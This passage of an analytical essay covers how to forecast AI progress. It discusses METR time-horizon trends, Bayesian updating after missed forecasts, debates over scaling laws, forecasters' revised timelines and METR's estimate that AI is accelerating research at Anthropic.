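At 50% success, the real horizon grew nearly as fast as METR's. At 80% it hardly grew, which supports Naam. Both rows extrapolate from only two points to shorter tasks, the 80% row much further, and researchers may have given agents harder work as the agents improved. The difference between the rows is still informative, because on METR's tasks the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at about the same rate. In OpenAI's work, success depended less on task length in October than in March. It depended heavily on the kind of task, with a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code to run models for users. A model that always fails at certain kinds of work will have a short 80% horizon even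 if it gets much better at the rest.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from METR's study of Anthropic. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimates that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. That would be hard to explain if agents were of little use in real research, though they can speed up a laboratory without reliably finishing long tasks. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending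 and other inputs. A trend plotted against dates looks the same under either explanation, but growth could accelerate further if AI is speeding up its own development, and will slow when spending slows if it depends on spending.

### Tasks that no system can yet do

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) argues that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks AI can already do at some minimal level, but performs badly for tasks it cannot do at all. He reproduces a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and could not do. The table does not include programming, mathematics, image generation or question answering, the abilities that stood out by 2025, so a forecaster who extended every trend in it would have missed them.

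Erdil concludes that people who extrapolate from current abilities will greatly underestimate AI progress over a decade. For tasks beyond current systems, he would reason from the resources a human brain uses, an input-based method with the weaknesses described earlier. He assumes, for example, that discovering algorithms as good as the brain's could take anywhere from the computation developers have already used, at most about 10^30 FLOP, to 10^45 FLOP, with each order of magnitude in that range equally likely. A thousandfold increase in computation by 2030 would cover three of those 15 orders of magnitude, giving a 20% chance of finding them, which he halves in case the model is wrong. The resulting 10% depends almost entirely on the assumption of equal likelihood.

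His criticism of extrapolation is stronger than his alternative, and it also applies to time horizons. METR's November update included a few tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A doubling time cannot be calculated from a score of zero, and the existing trend line is compatible both with the next model producing the first useful design and with models failing at this for years while their horizon on programming tasks grows from a week to a year.

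## When a forecast should be revised

A new model's performance almost never matches a forecast exactly, so a forecaster needs a way to tell an ordinary miss from a sign that the trend has changed. Bayes' rule provides one. The forecaster estimates how likely the new result would be if the old trend had continued and how likely it would be if the trend had changed, then divides the first probability by the second to get the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the earlier odds on the old trend by this ratio gives the new odds.

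### Updating after a slow year

Suppose a forecaster is weighing two hypotheses about the time horizon. It will double three times a year if the old trend continues, or once a year if progress has slowed. Under either hypothesis, growth in a single year varies around the prediction with a standard deviation of one doubling. The forecaster gives the old trend a probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Over the next year, the horizon grows by 1.5 doublings.

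This result is 1.5 standard deviations below what the old trend predicts and 0.5 above what the slowdown predicts. On a bell curve, the relative likelihoods are e^(−1.5²/2), or 0.32, and e^(−0.5²/2), or 0.88, so the likelihood ratio is 0.37. The odds fall from 4 to 1.47, and the probability of the old trend falls from 80% to about 60%. A second year with 1.5 doublings multiplies the odds by 0.37 again, which lowers the probability to about 35%. So one year at half the expected speed should weaken the forecaster's confidence in the old trend, and a second should lead the forecaster to favor the slowdown.

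These figures assume exact measurements, but measurements of time horizons are far from exact. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spanned nearly four doublings, which implies a standard deviation of about one doubling if it is a 95% interval. A year's growth is the difference between two such measurements. If their errors are independent, each adds as much variance as the year's own variation, so the total variance triples and the evidence becomes much weaker.

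| Doublings observed in one year | Probability of the old trend, exact measurement | The same, noisy measurement |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 89% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 74% |
| 1 | 35% | 67% |
| 0 | 7% | 51% |

With noise this large, two years at 1.5 doublings lower the probability only to 60%, the same as one exactly measured year would. METR gives different models the same tasks, so the measurement errors partly cancel and the correct probability usually lies between the two columns. A result of two doublings should not change the forecaster's mind, even though the forecast was three, because it is equally likely under both hypotheses.

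Benjamin Todd was similarly cautious about better-than-expected results in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Claude Mythos Preview seemed to be ahead of the trend, especially on tasks that require a model to act by itself. But it was a single data point, and it could have been explained by an unusually large increase in training compute, which Anthropic might not be able to repeat. Todd concluded that it was too early to tell whether AI progress had started to accelerate.

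The rule only compares hypotheses that the forecaster has listed. Suppose the year brings 4.5 doublings. A forecaster who considered only the old trend and a slowdown would become 99.8% sure of the old trend, even though the result is well above what that trend predicts. One who had started with 80% on the old trend, 10% on a slowdown and 10% on an acceleration to five doublings a year would raise the acceleration to 25%. Forecasters therefore benefit from keeping some probability on changes in both directions.

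### Finding the assumption that failed

A miss too large to be noise still does not show what was wrong. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, because scientists need other assumptions to derive a prediction from it. The philosopher W. V. Quine extended the argument to knowledge in general in 1951, and philosophers now call this the Duhem–Quine problem. Astronomers faced it when Uranus and Mercury strayed from their predicted orbits. Uranus did so because of an unknown planet, and Mercury because Newton's law of gravitation is inexact.

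The reception of GPT-5 in August 2025 is a more recent example. Many commentators took its modest improvements as a sign that AI was approaching its limits, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, noted that the leading models were clustering around similar scores. The AI newsletter Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* rejected this inference, arguing that GPT-5 was not a significantly bigger model, so nobody should have expected a large jump. GPT-5's time horizon also fitted METR's existing trend. The mistaken assumption about inputs was that a new GPT number meant far more compute. GPT-5 was therefore little evidence about what a much larger pretraining run would have achieved.

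Each of the five assumptions behind a dated forecast has its own typical sign of failure, and each failure calls for a different repair.

| Assumption | Observation that points to its failure | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| The curve is rightly fitted | Refitting the same runs, or tuning the small models better, changes the prediction | New constants |
| The curve continues | Large models trained by the same recipe miss the loss curve by a growing margin | New form |
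| Lower loss brings better task performance | Loss is on the curve, but the task score is not | New loss-to-task link |
| Changes in training leave the relation intact | Models made in the old way still fit, but models made in the new way do not | New regime, with its own fitted relation |
| Inputs grow as projected | The model fits the curve at the compute it really had, which was not the projected amount | New inputs |

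The correction to Kaplan and colleagues' rule for dividing compute belongs in the first row, because changing how small models were set up was enough to alter the exponent.

Bayes' rule can also be used to estimate which assumption caused a forecast to fail. Suppose that a model misses its forecast score and that exactly one assumption is at fault. Beforehand, the forecaster had put the chance of failure at 20% for the loss-to-task link, 10% each for the training regime and the inputs, and 5% each for the fit and the curve's continuation. If each failure was equally likely to produce the miss, the probability that the link is at fault is 40%. The developer then reports that the model used the planned compute and that its loss was on the curve. This leaves only the link and the regime, with probabilities of 67% and 33%. A forecaster with different initial doubts could correctly reach different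 probabilities from the same evidence.

It makes sense to check compute first, then loss, then the score, because each step rules out some possible causes of a missed forecast. Outsiders can rarely check the loss, since most developers keep it secret for their largest models. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI published in November 2026 how the perplexity of its pretraining had improved over time and called on other companies to do the same. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.937 corresponds to a perplexity of 6.9. If several companies published such figures, outsiders could tell whether the loss curve had bent or the loss had stopped predicting task scores.

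The problem also arises when a trend does better than expected. *METR Time Horizons* argues that if the horizon is doubling every three and a half months, at least one of three things must be true: AI systems could max out METR's and Epoch AI's tests without reaching general intelligence, the fast pace could be temporary, or general intelligence could arrive in the late 2020s. Anyone who doesn't believe the third must therefore doubt either that the tests measure general intelligence or that the pace will last, and different future observations would help settle each doubt.

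### Revision or rescue

A forecaster can keep a theory through any number of misses, because there is always some other assumption to blame. Gary Marcus accused the AI industry of doing this in November 2024. Reports were circulating that the newest large models had fallen short of expectations, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had just announced "the emergence of a new scaling law" for computation done when a model is used. The industry now spoke of three scaling laws instead of one: for pretraining, for further training afterwards, and for the time a model spends on a problem.

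Marcus objected that the new laws were empirical generalisations like the old one, so they too would stop holding. He added that longer computation was expensive and helped only with some problems, and that on others OpenAI's o1 did no better than GPT-4. Most importantly, he argued, "scaling" used to mean that developers could predict a model's performance almost exactly from its data and compute, which justified very large investments. It now meant only that performance would probably improve, by an unknown amount, if developers kept adjusting something.

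He overstates how well the old laws worked. They predicted loss, and forecasts of task performance were never close to exact. But his complaint about the new claim was fair when he made it, because Nadella named no quantity that a later model could fail to reach, and the charts OpenAI had published for o1 omitted the compute figures needed to fit a law.

Researchers can legitimately change the regime if the new one has its own scaling relation, which they then test. Engineers who replace propellers with jets can stop using the speed curve for propellers, but they have to measure the new engine and give up the claim that the old curve predicted its performance.

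The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a test for such cases in 1970. He held that scientists always adjust their assumptions to protect a central theory, and that this is acceptable if the adjusted theory makes new predictions and some of them come true. He called a research programme that does this progressive, and one whose adjustments only account for known results degenerating. Newton's theory passed this test when astronomers used it to predict Neptune. Astronomers also predicted a planet to explain Mercury's orbit, and that equally definite prediction failed.

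By this test, the three-law version of scaling was a rescue in November 2024 and has since partly become a revision. Khatri and colleagues' S-shaped curve for reinforcement learning correctly predicted the second half of a long training run, which the loss formula could not have done. The new regime also produced gains that the old one gave no reason to expect, largely without bigger training runs. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, rose from about 5% to 25% in less than a year, and that the best score on the FrontierMath problems rose from about 10% to 25%.

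However, the gains were most striking where a program or an answer key can check the answer. Marcus had written that the method would probably work best in closed domains such as mathematics, so his account passes Lakatos's test on this point. The tested relation is also narrower than the slogan. An investor cannot use a curve that predicts the rest of one run to work out what a given sum will buy, which is the standard Marcus set.

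Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* defends a stronger version of the reply. It argues that new methods have tended to arrive when an old one stopped improving with scale, and that they let scaling continue. If language models stop improving, there would probably be a few months of confusion while laboratories try the proposals they already have, and progress should then continue from the same point at the same rate. The essay concludes that forecasters should extrapolate the present trend even if they think language models will eventually fail.

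This argument makes the trend almost impossible to refute, because any gap can be explained by an unknown future method. It can still be tested because it predicts a delay of only "a few months", so a stall of two or three years would count clearly against it. That prediction is in tension with the essay's other estimate, which applies Lindy's law to the nine years since the transformer and gets a median wait of nine more years for an equally important advance, with a 25% chance of one within three years. If passing the wall took an advance of that size, the most natural forecast would be a delay of years. A few months is plausible only if a smaller improvement would be enough, like those of 2022 and 2024.

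### Forecasters who changed their dates

Forecasters rarely document their revisions well, because most people change their minds without writing down what they believed before. Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, documented a revision in August 2025. At the start of that year, he thought there was about a 25% chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029, and about a 50% chance by the start of 2033. After GPT-5, he lowered these to 15% and 45%.

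He did this even though the time horizon had grown faster than before, doubling about every 135 days in 2025 compared with about every 210 days over the longer run. His reason was that he had thought a more dramatic increase was quite likely. A large increase in reinforcement learning might have brought the horizon to eight hours by then, but METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. The year's data also fitted a single jump with o3 in April, followed by growth at close to the older pace.

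He built his new estimate from several steps. He expected the horizon to double about every 170 days, which would bring it to two-week tasks at the start of 2028. Completing month-long tasks 80% of the time by that date would need a doubling every 96 days, and he gave this a 25% chance. Automating all research engineering would probably take more than a year from there, and automating the rest of the research perhaps another three to 18 months. Lowering the estimate from 25% to 15% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 0.53, a moderate update. When a reader objected that he was reacting too strongly to one model, he replied on the Redwood Research blog that the update "isn't mostly from GPT-5", whose release had only prompted him to write up a year of evidence.

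Greenblatt mainly revised his causal model. He kept METR's measure and expected its trend to continue, but he gave less weight to the idea that more reinforcement learning would break the trend. The revision was reasonable, but the next year's data contradicted it. In January 2026 METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, shorter than the 96 days he had thought unlikely to last. Updating correctly on noisy evidence will sometimes make a forecast less accurate, so one such case is not a reason to reject the method.

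The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has revised its forecast more sharply. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, had AI systems coding autonomously in 2027 and rapidly improving themselves afterwards. At the beginning of 2026 the group moved its forecast for autonomous coding to the early 2030s and for superintelligence to 2034, as HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) reported. Kokotajlo wrote that things seemed to be going somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. This was a revision of the trend, but a smaller one than it appears, because the scenario described the group's single most likely path, whose dates were earlier than its median forecast.

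The group revised its dates again in April 2026, and by August Kokotajlo, its most bullish member, gave even odds of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. The term means AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all now thought such an AI would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Lifland's median had been about 2030.

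### What METR's estimate can support

The biggest reason for the November revision was METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled (range 1.3 to 3 times). On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an account of the study, Rodriguez writes that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but could not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess was that about 80% of the current acceleration came from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research.

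Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which is 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8). Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% even in their most aggressive model. They then estimated in several ways when the superhuman researcher would arrive.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| The group's existing model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
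| Straight-line growth in AI's "research taste" (its judgement about which experiments to run) | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the research speed-up gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the five methods share much of their data, and most of it comes from Anthropic. The first method filters the model's runs, which is a valid way to apply Bayes' rule, but fewer than 4% of the runs passed the filter, and those come from the edge of the model, where its assumptions are least tested. Also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May moves the date later.

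The filtered model also takes 1.7 as given, although METR's estimate is uncertain. As a rough check, suppose the true speed-up due to AI was either 1.7-fold, with a prior probability of 4%, or 1.2-fold, with a prior probability of 96%. Suppose also that METR's range, scaled down to AI's share, is a 90% interval. METR's finding is then only about four times more likely if the speed-up was 1.7-fold, which raises the probability of that speed-up to about 15%. A forecaster can reasonably reach a much higher probability by using other evidence or by trusting the old model less than its own 4% implies. Lifland and colleagues did both. They said their model had been wrong, but their preliminary search for the reason led to no strong conclusion.

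The November revision changed both the trend and the causal model. Even without further acceleration, the superhuman researcher would arrive by the end of 2027 if the recent pace continued in a straight line. Part of the change also comes from what was measured, because METR could include models that Anthropic had not released. The blogger thezvi notes that the public models alone could also fit a single jump in progress with Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate. Including the internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7-fold to 1.9-fold.

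Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises several reasons for caution given by METR. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, which would make the later pace look faster. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. The estimate could instead prove too low if AI takes over more of the research.

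Individual productivity is a poor guide to the pace of progress. Anthropic stated that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR used this figure and standard economic assumptions to conclude that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. His estimate assumes that each line of code is as useful as before, and some of his colleagues disagreed with his conclusion. Even if he is right, a laboratory whose researchers are twice as productive may advance much less than twice as fast, because its experiments also need compute.

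An acceleration can also have causes other than AI's help with research. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI fitted rival curves to four measures of capability and compared how well they predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models. METR likewise thinks that causes other than AI's help probably played a large part at Anthropic in late 2025. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a further reason for caution with figures from OpenAI's own work. The agents' 80% horizon there grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

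Because of Anthropic's redactions, few people can check the central claim. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic who wrote that the published version "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better concrete evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who co-wrote the 2020 scaling-law study, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how much.

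A reader who cannot inspect the evidence has only METR's judgement to go on, and has to ask how often such judgements are right. The judgement justifies a real update towards faster progress, but a smaller one than METR's own staff could make. The same blogger reaches a similar position in *Quickly, There's No Time* (thezvi). He thinks a superhuman researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, worries that some people are overreacting, and asks why others had waited for METR when the companies had been describing the acceleration for months.

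### Track records

Past errors can show whether a group of forecasters tends to overestimate or underestimate the speed of progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened up to October 2026. Many of the forecasts came from LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which asks the same questions of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting geopolitical events).

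| Group | Direction of error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Too slow, among the worst | Expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it was $100 billion by July |
| General public | Too slow, among the worst | On average, expected well under 23% on the LiveCodeBench Pro programming test by the end of 2026, but the best score was 53% a year earlier |
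| AI experts | Too slow, but by less | In a December 2024 survey, gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, which it seems to have done in September 2026 |
| Leaders of AI companies | Slightly too fast | Developments they expected within six months mostly took six to 18 |

The mathematical result still awaits formal validation, though Todd points out that AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. Most LEAP forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but a model reached that in April. Most also expected workers to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

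The mild verdict on company leaders is an average over claims, some of which were badly wrong. Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of all code by about September 2025. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* called this "very wrong", citing an estimate of about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that companies put into use. The estimate is rough because it came from Claude's reading of industry surveys, but both figures are far below 90%.

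*AI 2027* was more accurate than its reputation in early 2026 suggested. By the AI Futures Project's own estimate, events had moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. The scenario underestimated revenue, projecting $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

Todd attributes his errors to two mistakes. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a value halfway between the fast and slow trends. In the worked example above, a forecaster in that position would predict 2.6 doublings, the probability-weighted average of three and one. That average is sensible for some decisions, but it hides that the forecaster expects one of two quite different outcomes. Todd's second mistake was to think of benchmark gains in percentage points, although on a steady logarithmic trend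 a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

These results are good evidence that forecasters underestimated AI progress between early 2025 and late 2026. They are much weaker evidence that forecasters always underestimate it, because a single cause, faster progress than expected, affected nearly every question. Dozens of misses in the same direction may therefore provide little more evidence than one. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on national output or employment, and adding a fixed correction to every forecast would have made those forecasts less accurate.

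Scores for individuals are even harder to interpret. The outcomes of three of Todd's five formal forecasts fell inside his stated range. If these were 80% ranges on independent questions, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get three or fewer inside the range 26% of the time.

### Conditions to state in advance

A forecaster can prevent many later arguments by writing down in advance what would change the forecast. In the worked example, suppose the forecaster will give up the old trend once its probability drops below 50%. With exact measurements, that happens after one year with fewer than 1.3 doublings. If measurements are as noisy as METR's interval for Opus 4.6 implies, even a year without growth would not be enough, and the forecaster would need to see fewer than 2.6 doublings over two years. Someone who needs an answer sooner has to commit in advance to a less noisy measure, such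 as an average over many benchmarks.

The forecast should also specify which version of the test it uses, since METR's change of tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by about a third without any change in the model. It should specify which check applies to each of the five assumptions, and which reasons for a missed forecast will be accepted. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". That condition is fair, but the group may well need to invoke it, because Amodei publicly called for slower development in September 2026. The group would prevent a later dispute by stating how long a pause, or how large a cut in training compute, would count as substantial.

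A forecast should also define the event it predicts in testable terms. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to translate this into testable terms before arguing against it. If a company supplied those terms itself, it would find a failed forecast much harder to explain away.

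Finally, a single distant date is a weak test of a forecast, even when the terms are precise. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If it doesn't, the odds that a forecaster who gave it 50% is more reliable than one who gave it 5% fall by only about half. Intermediate predictions give more information, and sooner. For example, Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's figures that Claude will be leading the company's internal research by mid-2027. If people are still leading most of it then, forecasters will already have a reason to revise their dates, six months before 2028 begins.
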